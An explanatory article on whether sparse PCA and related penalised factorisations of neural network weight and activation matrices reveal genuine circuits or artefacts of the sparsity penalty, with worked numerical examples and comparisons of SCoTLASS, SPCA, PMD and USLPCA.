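# Sparse principal component analysis of neural network weights: interpretable circuits or effects of the penalty?

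## What is a sparse factor of a network's matrix?

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is a family of statistical methods that summarise a table of numbers by a few components, each of which uses only a few of the table's columns. Statisticians developed it for data such as gene measurements and weather records, where an ordinary component mixes hundreds or thousands of variables and is hard to interpret. A trained neural network consists largely of tables of numbers that are no easier to interpret, and sparse PCA and related methods reduce them to short lists of neurons or connections. Because the analyst asked for short lists, their shortness alone is no evidence that they correspond to working parts of the network, even though they can look like such parts.

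### Layers as matrices

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. The main step in each layer multiplies the input values x by a matrix W of learned numbers, called weights, to give the output values y = Wx. The entry in row i and column j of W determines how strongly input j raises or lowers output i, so each row holds the weights into one output neuron and each column holds the weights out of one input. The layer then usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

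Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use such matrices in pairs. In the standard form, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one matrix maps a vector to a wide set of neurons, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the vector's original size. The vector comes from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes layers as "reading" from this stream and "writing" to it, and notes that a layer with such a pair of matrices typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

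An activation matrix, unlike a weight matrix, records the values a network computes when a researcher runs it on many inputs. It has one row per input (or per token, the word fragment a language model works on) and one column per neuron. The same software can factor either kind of matrix, but the weights determine what the layer would do with any input, while the activations only show what it did with the inputs the researcher chose.

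### Why ordinary components are hard to name

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a data table whose rows are observations and whose columns are variables. It subtracts each column's mean, finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) shows that this amounts to a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred table. The SVD splits any matrix exactly into a sum of factors of the form s·u·vᵀ, ordered by their strength s, with the u's at right angles to one another and the v's likewise. When the matrix holds a layer's weights, each factor takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by s, and adds that much of u to the output.

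A layer with four inputs and four outputs is enough to show the difficulty:

```
W =   3  3  1  1
      3  3  1  1
      1  1  3  3
      1  1  3  3
```

In W, inputs 1 and 2 drive outputs 1 and 2 strongly, inputs 3 and 4 drive outputs 3 and 4 strongly, and weak connections run between the two groups. The SVD splits W into two factors that sum exactly to it. The first has strength 8, reads equally from all four inputs and writes equally to all four outputs, which contributes 2 to every entry. The second has strength 4. It reads the first pair of inputs minus the second pair and writes the same contrast to the outputs, which adds 1 to each entry in the strong blocks and subtracts 1 from the others. Both factors involve every neuron, so neither isolates the connection from the first pair of inputs to the first pair of outputs.

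The SVD finds the largest possible factors at right angles to each other, and neither requirement tends to produce zeros. When there are few variables, people can often interpret the factors without zeros. Jolliffe and Cadima, for example, analyse nine measurements of fossil teeth and interpret the first two components as overall size and an aspect of shape. With thousands of neurons, this kind of interpretation mostly fails.

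### The hope and the worry

A sparse factor is the same object, s·u·vᵀ, with most entries of u or v (or both) equal to zero. The usual way to get one is to add an L1 (LASSO) penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It shrinks all the entries and sets some to exactly zero. Another way is to cap the number of nonzero entries. With a cap of two inputs and two outputs, the best single factor of the matrix above has strength 6 and reproduces one of the two blocks of 3s. A second factor of the same kind reproduces the other. Together they make the two pairs visible and leave only the eight 1s unaccounted for.

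Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs, describes mechanisms as circuits. A circuit is a small set of network parts and connections that is sufficient for a behaviour and whose removal damages that behaviour. Sparse factors of a weight matrix appeal to researchers in this field because they have the form expected of part of a circuit, with a few input neurons, a few output neurons, and a strength. If training builds a network out of separate mechanisms, and each mechanism uses few neurons, a factor with few nonzero entries might be one mechanism.

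Superposition puts the second "if" in doubt. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, which stores the first minus the second. A value of 1 means that the first is present and −1 that the second is, and a ReLU readout is wrong only when both occur at once. If each occurs independently on 5% of inputs, that happens on one input in 400. A linear readout does much worse, recovering at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

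If networks store features in superposition, a feature may be spread over many neurons, and no factor confined to a few neurons will match it. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with one neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons. With either superposition or rotation, a real feature may involve many neurons, so a sparse factor may miss it.

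In the opposite failure, the procedure returns a short list of neurons that corresponds to no part of the network. Suppose every entry of the matrix is 2, so that no group of inputs has a special tie to any group of outputs, and apply the same cap of two inputs and two outputs. The procedure again returns a factor with two inputs and two outputs, but there are 36 equally good choices, and an accident of the algorithm, such as its starting point, determines which one appears. Someone shown only the list of neurons could not tell this case from the earlier one. The factor captures 25% of the squared entries here, compared with 45% before, but only someone who had run both matrices could make that comparison.

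Real data rarely offer such a clear contrast. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a LASSO-constrained PCA of winter sea-level pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere. The first ordinary component accounted for 21% of the variation and showed the Arctic Oscillation, a north–south pressure gradient in the Atlantic and, more weakly, in the Pacific. Under the constraint, the loadings at many points became exactly zero and the Atlantic gradient dominated completely, a pattern known as the North Atlantic Oscillation. This component accounted for 17% of the variation. The second component hardly changed and still accounted for 13%. The 21% and 17% figures don't establish whether the atmosphere "really" has the wide pattern or the narrow one.

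Similar doubts apply to more widely used sparse tools for networks. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### Three places to put the zeros

Sparse PCA and sparse autoencoders are different methods, and much confusion comes from the several meanings of "sparse". In sparse PCA, the zeros are in the factor itself. Each sparse factor in the four-neuron example leaves out two inputs and two outputs, whatever the layer is processing.

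A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are neurons, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients for each input. This penalty does not apply to the directions themselves, so a direction may involve every neuron in the layer. A factor can therefore involve few neurons without being rarely active, or the reverse. For example, a sparse PCA component might involve three neurons and be active on every input, while an SAE direction might involve four thousand and be active on one input in ten thousand.

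The third option is to train a different network whose weights are themselves sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that pruning such models to the parts needed for simple tasks left circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those pruned from dense models of comparable pretraining loss. Disabling a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models.

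Those results do not transfer to sparse factors of an ordinary network, because a zero in a sparse factor leaves a connection out of the description without removing it from the network. In a weight-sparse network, the connection does not exist. In the example layer, the input (0, 0, 1, 1) produces 2 at each of outputs 1 and 2 through the weak connections, but the two sparse factors together give 0 for both.

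Sparse PCA can place the zeros in either the component weights or the loadings. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* (Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes component weights, which combine the variables into a component's score, from loadings, which rebuild the variables from the scores. In ordinary PCA the two are equal up to scale, and people use the names interchangeably. With sparsity they differ, and *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* adds that neither then equals the singular vectors. For an activation matrix, sparse component weights mean that a score can be computed from a few neurons. Sparse loadings amount to a different claim about the network, which is that the score helps to rebuild only a few neurons.

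Researchers have rarely run classical sparse PCA on network weights, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related methods: factorisations with a hard cap on the number of nonzero entries, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and parameter decomposition, which splits trained weights into components. Applying a finding about one of these methods to another requires an argument.

### What "explained variance" means for a weight matrix

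PCA suits an activation matrix well enough because each row corresponds to an input, more inputs could be collected, and variance means variation across inputs. Barez and colleagues trace this use of PCA to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how those states changed over a sentence.

A weight matrix is an unusual input for PCA because its rows are neurons, each appearing once, rather than a sample from a larger population that the analyst hopes to learn about. The standard formula for the proportion of variance explained divides one squared singular value by the sum of them all. *Inference on the proportion of variance explained in principal component analysis* (Perry, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula, treats the data table as a fixed signal plus random noise so that there is an underlying share to estimate,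 and derives confidence intervals for that share. With trained weights, the analyst already has the whole matrix, so the formula gives only a factor's share of the sum of squared entries. In the example, the squared entries add up to 80 and the squared strengths of the two SVD factors are 64 and 16, so the first factor "explains" 80% of the matrix.

The first factor has 80% of the squared weight but may contribute much less than 80% of the layer's output. On the input (1, 1, −1, −1) it contributes nothing, and the second factor produces the entire output. If most inputs to the layer looked like that, the first factor would contribute little. The share of squared entries matches the average share of squared output when the input coordinates are equally large on average and unrelated to one another, which may not be true of real activations. The share can also change when the network's behaviour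 does not. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same, but makes the squared entries in that neuron's row a hundred times larger.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers computed the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer, which are the direct connections between tokens, features and outputs that result from multiplying its matrices together. They measured how removing a weight changed the model's loss, and found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were useful. These weights are products of matrices in a very small model, so the finding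 does not carry over directly to factors of a single raw matrix. But it suggests that a large share of squared weight is poor evidence of importance.

Centring also removes part of what the layer computes. Every column of the example has mean 2, and subtracting it, as PCA requires, turns each entry into 1 or −1. The first factor disappears and the second then explains 100% of the variance. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original layer gives 8 on every output and the centred one gives 0. An analyst can set aside the column means of a data table because they only give the location of the cloud of points, but in a weight matrix arranged like this one, a column mean is the average effect of an input on all the outputs. Transposing the matrix before centring would instead remove the average of each output's incoming weights, and nothing about a layer determines whether its rows or its columns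 should be treated as the observations.

How much centring matters depends on the matrix. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, prove that when the mean vector is long enough relative to the spread of the rows, the first singular vector of the uncentred matrix lies close to the mean direction. This happens in the example. Jolliffe and Cadima report that centred and uncentred analyses often share more similar directions than one might expect. But Kim and You point out that common covariance routines subtract the mean automatically, so a researcher who passes network weights to a standard PCA function may interpret factors of the centred matrix instead of the matrix the network uses. For weights, the safer starting point is the uncentred SVD, together with sparse methods that factor a matrix directly and don't require treating its rows as observations.

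## How do LASSO-based methods compute sparse factors?

Standard software computes the SVD of a matrix exactly, but that solution is no longer available when the entries of the factors are limited. Statisticians have proposed several ways to compute sparse factors instead. These methods limit different quantities, and they can return different lists of neurons for the same matrix.

Nearly all LASSO-based methods use soft-thresholding, which moves every number in a list towards zero by a fixed amount Δ and stops at zero any number that would cross it. With Δ = 2, the list (5, −4, 1) becomes (3, −2, 0). This rule follows from the L1 penalty, which grows by the same amount for each unit of a coefficient's size. If moving a coefficient away from zero would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, the coefficient is set to zero. Larger coefficients shrink by a fixed amount. A cap on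 the number of nonzero entries leads to hard-thresholding, which leaves the largest entries in absolute value unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With a cap of two, the original list becomes (5, −4, 0).

### SCoTLASS: a limit on the absolute sum

Jolliffe, Trendafilov and Uddin (2003), in *A modified principal component technique based on the LASSO*, brought the L1 penalty from regression into PCA. Their method, SCoTLASS, keeps PCA's aim of maximising variance. Given the correlation matrix R of p variables, it looks for the vector a with the largest variance aᵀRa, among vectors that have length 1, lie at right angles to the earlier components, and satisfy

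```
|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₚ| ≤ t
```

For a vector of length 1 with p entries, the sum of the absolute values ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to √p, when all entries are equal in absolute value. If the limit t on this sum is below 1, there is no solution. Setting t = 1 restricts each component to a single variable, and setting t to √p or more gives ordinary PCA.

The test case for SCoTLASS was 13 measurements on each of 180 pine pitprops. The first ordinary component explains 32.4% of the variance, while the first SCoTLASS component explains 26.7% with t = 2.25 and 19.6% with t = 1.75.

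The problem is hard to solve computationally because it has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Even two variables with equal variance give two equally good solutions that are mirror images of each other. Jolliffe and colleagues tried several algorithms, including simulated annealing, and used a projected gradient method, which improves a starting vector step by step while keeping it within the constraints. Each value of t needs a new run that takes a lot of computation, and there is little basis for choosing t.

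### SPCA: PCA as a regression

*Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2006) instead treats PCA as a set of regressions. Regressing an ordinary component's scores on all the variables, with a ridge penalty (proportional to the sum of squared coefficients), gives the component's direction multiplied by a constant. Rescaling the coefficients to length 1 removes the constant, so the ridge penalty doesn't change the direction. It is included to make the solution unique when there are more variables than observations. Adding an L1 penalty then sets some coefficients to zero, as it does in other regressions.

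Their method, SPCA, fits all the components together. With X as the data table, B as the matrix of component weights and A as the matrix of loadings, it solves

```
minimise  ‖X − XBAᵀ‖² + λ·Σ‖βⱼ‖² + Σ λⱼ·‖βⱼ‖₁   with AᵀA = I
```

where βⱼ is column j of B and ‖βⱼ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. The product XB holds the component scores, and multiplying by Aᵀ rebuilds the data from them. Both penalties apply to B, so A stays dense. Zou and colleagues call the sparse vectors loadings, but they are component weights.

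The elastic net combines the two penalties. Zou explained in a talk on the method that a regression with the L1 penalty alone selects at most as many variables as there are observations, and tends to pick one variable from a correlated group and ignore the others. Applied to activations, it would tend to select one neuron from a group of neurons that are active together.

The algorithm alternates between A and B:

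1. Set A to the loadings of the first k ordinary components.
2. For each component, regress the scores Xαⱼ on all the variables with the elastic-net penalty, which gives βⱼ. Here αⱼ is column j of A.
3. Compute the SVD of XᵀXB, written UDVᵀ, and set A = UVᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then rescale each βⱼ to length 1.

The last step is flawed because it rescales B without updating A, so the two no longer fit together as an approximation of the data (Camacho, Smilde and colleagues, 2019, *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*).

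Most of the computation goes into the regressions. With more observations than variables, each can take on the order of p³ operations, and Zou and colleagues recommend this version for p below about 100. For 4,096 neurons, that is on the order of 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per component in each pass. They also derive a much faster version by letting the ridge penalty grow without limit, which reduces step 2 to a single soft-thresholding operation. They applied it to 16,063 genes measured in 144 samples. The leading ordinary component explained 46% of the variance, and a sparse one using 2.5% of the genes explained 40%.

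An analyst could also compute ordinary components and set the small entries to zero. This simple thresholding does fairly well by explained variance. Zou and colleagues compared it with SCoTLASS and SPCA on six components of the pitprops data, matching the number of nonzero entries. With 47 nonzero entries, SCoTLASS explained 69.3% of the variance and simple thresholding explained 80.2%. With 18, SPCA explained 75.8% and simple thresholding explained 71.9%. On the gene data, simple thresholding explained slightly more variance than SPCA at every sparsity level tested.

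Simple thresholding, which keeps only the largest entries of an ordinary component, can pick the wrong variables. Zou and colleagues built an example with ten variables and three hidden factors. Variables 1–4 follow the first factor, 5–8 follow the second, and 9 and 10 follow a third that is mostly a copy of the second. In the first ordinary component, the entries for variables 9 and 10 have an absolute value of 0.401, and those for variables 5–8 have 0.395. Keeping the four largest entries therefore selects 9, 10 and only two of variables 5–8. SPCA selected all of 5–8 for the first component and 1–4 for the second. However, Zou and colleagues had told both methods to use four variables, so the example does not test whether SPCA can find the right number.

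### PMD: alternating soft-thresholding

SCoTLASS and SPCA both treat rows as observations, which suits an activation matrix better than a weight matrix. Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009), in *A penalized matrix decomposition, with applications to sparse principal components*, introduced a method that treats rows and columns alike. For a weight matrix W, penalised matrix decomposition (PMD) looks for an output direction u and an input direction v that

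```
maximise  uᵀWv   with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, ‖v‖ ≤ 1, ‖u‖₁ ≤ c₁, ‖v‖₁ ≤ c₂
```

The maximum is the factor's strength s, and s·u·vᵀ is the best approximation of W within the limits. Witten and colleagues assume the matrix has an overall mean of zero, but the algorithm runs equally well on a layer's uncentred matrix.

The problem is hard in u and v together and easy in either one when the other stays fixed:

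1. Start with some v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv, soft-threshold it and rescale the result to length 1. This is u. If its absolute sum is above c₁ without any thresholding, find by binary search the Δ that brings the sum to exactly c₁.
3. Compute Wᵀu and treat it in the same way, with c₂, to get a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until u and v stop changing, and set s = uᵀWv.

Without the limits, this is the power method, a standard way to compute the leading factor of the SVD. One pass over a 4,096 by 1,024 weight matrix takes about 8 million multiplications plus the binary searches, so PMD is practical at the scale of real layers.

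The steps can be worked by hand for the four-neuron layer, whose weights are 3 in two blocks and 1 elsewhere. With both limits set to √2 (about 1.41) and a starting vector v = (1, 0, 0, 0), Wv = (3, 3, 1, 1). Applying a threshold of 1 gives (2, 2, 0, 0), which rescales to u = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Then Wᵀu = (4.24, 4.24, 1.41, 1.41), and thresholding and rescaling this gives v = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Further steps leave u and v unchanged, so the factor is the first block, with a strength of 6.

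If we loosen both limits to 1.6, the algorithm converges to u = v = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) with strength 6.56, and the factor has no zeros. The limit applies to the sum of the absolute values, so a small change in it can expand a list of two neurons to four.

The result also depends on the starting point. From v = (0, 0, 1, 0), with the limits back at 1.41, the same steps return the second block, which is just as strong. If the 3s in that block were 2s, the algorithm would still return it, with a strength of 4, and miss the factor of strength 6. Witten and colleagues suggest starting from the first right singular vector, which would avoid this problem. *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* presents the same loop with random starts. The singular-vector start fails on the original four-neuron matrix because all entries of that vector are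 equal. All entries of Wv are then equal too, so no threshold can bring the absolute sum of u below 2, and the outcome would depend on rounding error.

Witten and colleagues acknowledge that PMD may miss the global optimum, but report that in their experience it converges to interpretable factors when the penalties are appropriate. This offers little reassurance to anyone applying PMD to a network, because a tight limit produces sparse factors from any matrix.

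To get further factors, PMD subtracts s·u·vᵀ from the matrix and runs again. This step, called deflation, introduces its own distortions. Dropping the limit on u gives a variant for sparse PCA, whose first component solves the SCoTLASS problem exactly if the algorithm reaches the global optimum. On breast cancer gene data, with the number of nonzeros matched on average, this variant explained substantially more variance than SPCA, whereas SPCA had explained more than SCoTLASS on the pitprops data. We can't tell from these two comparisons which approach fits better, because they used different formulas for the variance explained by correlated components. Camacho and colleagues argue that the formula Zou and colleagues used is generally incorrect.

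### Capping the number of nonzeros

A cap on the number of nonzeros lets the analyst control the length of the list directly. Trying every list to find the best one is infeasible because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 neurons from 1,000, so capped methods also alternate.

USLPCA, which Adachi and Trendafilov introduced in 2016, minimises ‖X − TPᵀ‖² while limiting each column of the loadings P to exactly k nonzero entries. The columns of the scores T have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With the scores fixed, the method regresses each variable on each component separately and keeps the k largest coefficients per component without shrinking them. With the loadings fixed, an SVD gives the new scores. Each step takes little computation and is stable because every regression has a single predictor. However, Adachi and Trendafilov found that the method can stop at solutions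 far from the best one.

SPCA can also return a fixed number of nonzeros, because its regression algorithm computes the whole sequence of solutions as the penalty changes. It still shrinks the remaining coefficients. Statisticians disagree about whether shrinkage is a defect. In ordinary regression, Zou and Hastie favour it because best-subset selection either keeps or drops each variable entirely, which makes the selection extremely unstable. However, shrinkage makes the remaining coefficients too small.

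### Choosing how sparse to be

Every method leaves the analyst to set a number: t, λ, c or k. There are three common ways to do so.

Witten and colleagues choose the limits by cross-validation. They hide a random tenth of the matrix entries, fit PMD to the rest, and measure the squared error on the hidden entries. They do this for ten non-overlapping tenths and choose the limits with the lowest average error. This relies on the matrix being a shared pattern plus noise that is unrelated from entry to entry, so that a factor fitted too closely to the visible entries predicts the hidden ones badly. Gene measurements plausibly fit that description. A trained weight matrix contains no measurement error, and its hidden weights are as much a part of the layer as the visible ones. Cross-validation then finds the limits at which weights best predict one another, which may have little to do with what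 the layer computes. It also counts a zero in a factor as a prediction of zero, so tuning one factor at a time penalises each factor for leaving out groups that later factors would cover.

A permutation test compares the real data with shuffled copies. Witten and colleagues used one with a relative of PMD that finds correlated combinations of columns in two tables. Their tables held gene activity and DNA copy number for 89 tumour samples. They shuffled the samples in one table, refitted, and counted how often the shuffled correlation was at least as large as the real one. The result was significant for every chromosome except chromosome 2. They had set the penalties beforehand, so the test assessed the factors but did not choose their sparsity. An analyst could choose the penalty by running the test at several values and keeping the one where the real correlation most exceeds the shuffled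 ones.

Such a test assumes that samples would be interchangeable if the two tables were unrelated. It is less clear what to shuffle in a single weight matrix. Shuffling all the entries also removes differences in overall weight size between neurons, and a trained matrix might score better than its shuffled copies for that reason alone.

The simplest option is to fix the number of nonzero loadings. Witten and colleagues consider this acceptable when the aim is to describe a data set, and they chose limits that gave about 25 genes per chromosome. Zou and colleagues instead plotted explained variance against the penalty and looked for a good compromise, giving variance priority over sparsity. A fixed number is harmless if the analyst knows how many variables belong together, but nobody knows beforehand how many neurons a mechanism in a network uses. If a researcher asks for twenty neurons per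 factor, the method can only provide evidence about which twenty belong together.

### One matrix, several answers

Component weights and loadings coincide in PCA but not in sparse PCA. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun demonstrate in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* how far apart they can get, using a table of five observations and three variables, shown here with one line per variable:

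```
variable 1:   0.63  −1.56   0.04   1.07  −0.18
variable 2:   0.52  −0.88   0.83   0.80  −1.27
variable 3:   0.11   0.30   1.14   0.06  −1.61
```

They built it without noise from two components with loadings (2, 1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41, 2). They then ran SPCA and USLPCA, requesting one zero per component. They started each method once from the singular vectors and 100 times from random values, and kept the random start with the lowest loss. Each method minimises its own loss, so loss values are comparable only within a method.

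| Method and start | Coefficients | Component 1 | Component 2 | Loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | weights and loadings | (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0 | 100% |
| SPCA, singular vectors | weights | (0, 1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 5.66 | 100% |
| SPCA, random | weights | (0.83, 0.56, 0) | (0, 0.02, 1.14) | 5.11 | 100% |
| USLPCA, singular vectors | loadings | (1.85, 1.85, 0) | (0.77, 0, −1.85) | 1.17 | 90.2% |
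| USLPCA, random | loadings | (2, 1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41, 2) | 0 | 100% |

Only USLPCA with random starts recovered the loadings that Park and colleagues had built into the data. When USLPCA started from the singular vectors, it got stuck near them and returned a second component that contrasts variables 1 and 3, although the true second component does not involve variable 1.

In the first SPCA solution, the first component uses only variable 2, yet its scores are identical to those of the ordinary component, which uses all three variables. The scores match because variable 2 is the sum of variables 1 and 3, divided by 1.41. For every observation, 0.50 times variable 1 plus 0.71 times variable 2 plus 0.50 times variable 3 therefore equals 1.41 times variable 2. The component's loadings are still (0.50, 0.71, 0.50). If the variables were neurons, one neuron would have a nonzero component weight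 and three would have nonzero loadings, and both descriptions of the component would be correct.

The two SPCA solutions also explain exactly the same variance. The data give no reason to prefer either, and only the penalty separates them.

### How often the methods find the right variables

Park and colleagues then simulated 1,800 data sets, each with two components and 100 observations. They varied the number of variables (50 or 500), the share of zeros (50% or 90%) and the share of noise (none, 10% or 50%). They placed the true zeros in the singular vectors, in the loadings only, or in the component weights only. Most earlier simulations had left out the last case. They gave both methods the correct number of zeros and ran each from the singular vectors alone and from 20 starting points, 19 of them random.

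Every method identified the zeros perfectly when they were in the singular vectors or the loadings and there was no noise, but all the methods did poorly when the zeros were in the component weights, even without noise. USLPCA identified zeros better than SPCA overall, including on data built with sparse component weights, the structure SPCA assumes. Multiple starts helped, most of all when the component weights were sparse.

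A researcher who checked only the scores and the explained variance would not have noticed these failures in the list of variables. For data with sparse component weights, the median similarity between true and estimated scores was above 0.9 in most conditions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The starting point made no visible difference to explained variance.

Park and colleagues applied the methods to two real datasets, with mixed results. The first contained 1,000 people's answers to 120 personality questions, which they analysed using five components of 24 questions each. All the methods broadly recovered the five traits that the questionnaire measures, and SPCA selected the same questions from both kinds of starting point. The second contained gene activity from 27 people, with 1,107 variables, which they analysed using three components of 107 variables each. The two SPCA runs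 each explained 36.6% of the variance but shared only 28.3% of their selected variables, compared with about 10% for two random selections of that size. The two USLPCA runs shared 57.3% of their selected variables and explained about 16% of the variance.

A table of activations can resemble either case. Researchers can usually run a network on more inputs, so a shortage of observations is easier to fix than it is with patients. But more inputs do not help if the activations of some neurons are close to combinations of the activations of others, as in the three-variable table.

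Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues compared six methods in 2021, also on simulated data with the three kinds of sparse structure and on data from the same two fields. They measured estimation error, the rate of misidentified zeros and explained variance. They recommend sparse loadings for exploring the structure of data and sparse component weights for summarising it. The later simulation is consistent with that advice. SPCA explained more variance than USLPCA when the component weights were sparse, while USLPCA was better at finding zeros.

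### What the zeros mean for a network

*Revealing the Joint Mechanisms in Traditional Data Linked With Big Data* recommends sparse component weights for tasks such as calculating a genetic risk score from a selection of variables. For an activation matrix, the equivalent is a low-compute monitor that calculates a score from a few neurons. Other neurons may carry the same information, and the next layer may use those instead.

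Sparse loadings instead indicate which neurons vary with a component. *A flexible framework for sparse simultaneous component based data integration* found that variables with zero loadings on a component were nearly uncorrelated with it, while component weights had no such relation to correlation. It also notes that sparse loadings may leave many variables unreconstructed, so a neuron with zero loadings on every component may still be quite active.

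For a weight matrix, a PMD factor gives a list of input neurons and a list of output neurons, which together describe what the factor computes. But if some input neurons are strongly correlated on real inputs, a different vector of input weights v could produce nearly the same scores.

In *Unifying Weights and Loadings in Sparse Component Analysis*, a 2026 conference abstract, Chaniyara and Van Deun propose forcing component weights and loadings to be equal, which removes the choice between them. They cap the number of nonzero coefficients instead of shrinking coefficients, because a cap introduces less bias and is good at identifying which coefficients are truly nonzero. They report stable and interpretable components in simulations and on one real data set, but give no figures.

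Treating component weights and loadings as equal is an assumption about the data, and the three-variable table violates it. For a pair of vectors to serve as both and rebuild the table exactly, they would have to be at right angles and lie in the plane that contains its observations. The only directions in that plane with a zero are (2, 1.41, 0), (0, 1.41, 2) and (1, 0, −1), and no two of them are at right angles, so the vectors cannot both contain a zero. Zhang, Yang and Xue (2022) noted in *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* that even SPCA still lacked theoretical guarantees sixteen years after its introduction, and they set out to provide them.

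## How does the penalty change what comes out?

Take a weight matrix that holds a single mechanism and no noise. The mechanism reads from five input neurons along the direction v = (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which has length 1, and writes to an output direction u with strength s, so the matrix is s·u·vᵀ. The SVD returns this factor exactly. Penalised matrix decomposition (PMD), which finds factors by repeated soft-thresholding, does not when the limit on v is tight. With a limit of 4/√10 (about 1.265) on the absolute sum of v and no limit on u, its steps are as follows, in units of s:

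```
neuron                        1      2      3      4      5
true direction v            0.70   0.50   0.40   0.30   0.10
after a threshold of 0.4    0.30   0.10   0      0      0
factor 1, length 1          0.95   0.32   0      0      0
left after deflation       −0.08   0.24   0.40   0.30   0.10
after a threshold of 0.25   0      0      0.15   0.05   0
factor 2, length 1          0      0      0.95   0.32   0
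```

Each factor is (3, 1)/√10 on its two neurons. The first captures 67.6% of the matrix's squared size. Deflation then subtracts it, which leaves neurons 3 and 4 with the largest entries, and the second factor captures another 22.5%. An analyst would see two mechanisms that share no input neurons, although the matrix has only one mechanism. A third run would add a factor on neurons 2 and 4 that captures 7.6%.

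With any limit of 2 or more, PMD would have returned v itself, but an analyst cannot know that in advance. The one clue in the output is that all three factors write to the same direction u. Putting a limit on u as well would weaken that clue, because PMD would then split the list of outputs in the same way.

### Distorted and missing entries

Soft-thresholding subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient, which leaves the large coefficients in a regression too small. In a factor, rescaling to length 1 hides this shrinkage, and the error shows up as distorted proportions instead. Neuron 1's entry is 1.4 times neuron 2's in the true direction but 3 times neuron 2's in the first factor. It rises from 0.70 to 0.95, while the factor's strength falls to 82% of s.

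The threshold also removes entries that are not small. Neuron 3 disappears from the first factor even though it has more than half the weight of neuron 1. The cut-off depends on the other entries in the direction at the time, so PMD drops an entry of 0.4 from the first factor but keeps one of 0.3 in the second.

For regression, *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) shows that shrinkage also makes selection worse. The bias in the large coefficients interferes with the choice among the others, so the LASSO can miss coefficients up to √q times its nominal threshold, where q is the number of coefficients that matter. For q = 100, that is 10 times the threshold.

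The LASSO can also select irrelevant variables. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* derives a condition on the correlations between variables that must hold for the LASSO to select the right ones reliably, however much data there is. The condition can fail with only four variables. Suppose three of them matter and have correlations of −0.4 with one another, while the fourth is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.23 with each of the three. No setting of the penalty then makes the LASSO reliably select exactly the right three. The paper also cites an earlier proof that the penalty with the best predictions admits many irrelevant variables, which is a problem for anyone who sets the penalty by cross-validation and then interprets the selected variables.

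These theorems concern regression with noise. They are fairly directly relevant to SPCA, which computes its component weights by regression. PMD uses the same thresholding step in a different problem, so the theorems suggest only by analogy that PMD may have similar flaws.

### Correlated neurons

The five-neuron matrix could equally be a rank-one activation matrix with a row for each input. The neurons' activity then rises and falls in fixed proportion, so every pair has a correlation of 1. A LASSO regression of the component's score on the five neurons keeps only neuron 1, because each unit of coefficient on neuron 1 adds the most to the predicted score. If the analyst first standardises the neurons to equal variance, the five columns become identical. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that the LASSO then has no unique solution, because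 the total coefficient can be divided among identical variables in any proportion without changing the fit or the penalty.

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, which forces identical variables to have equal coefficients. For variables that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie show that two coefficients of the same sign differ by at most an amount proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the variables and λ₂ is the ridge penalty. At the same λ₂, the bound for a correlation of 0.99 is about a seventh of the bound for 0.5.

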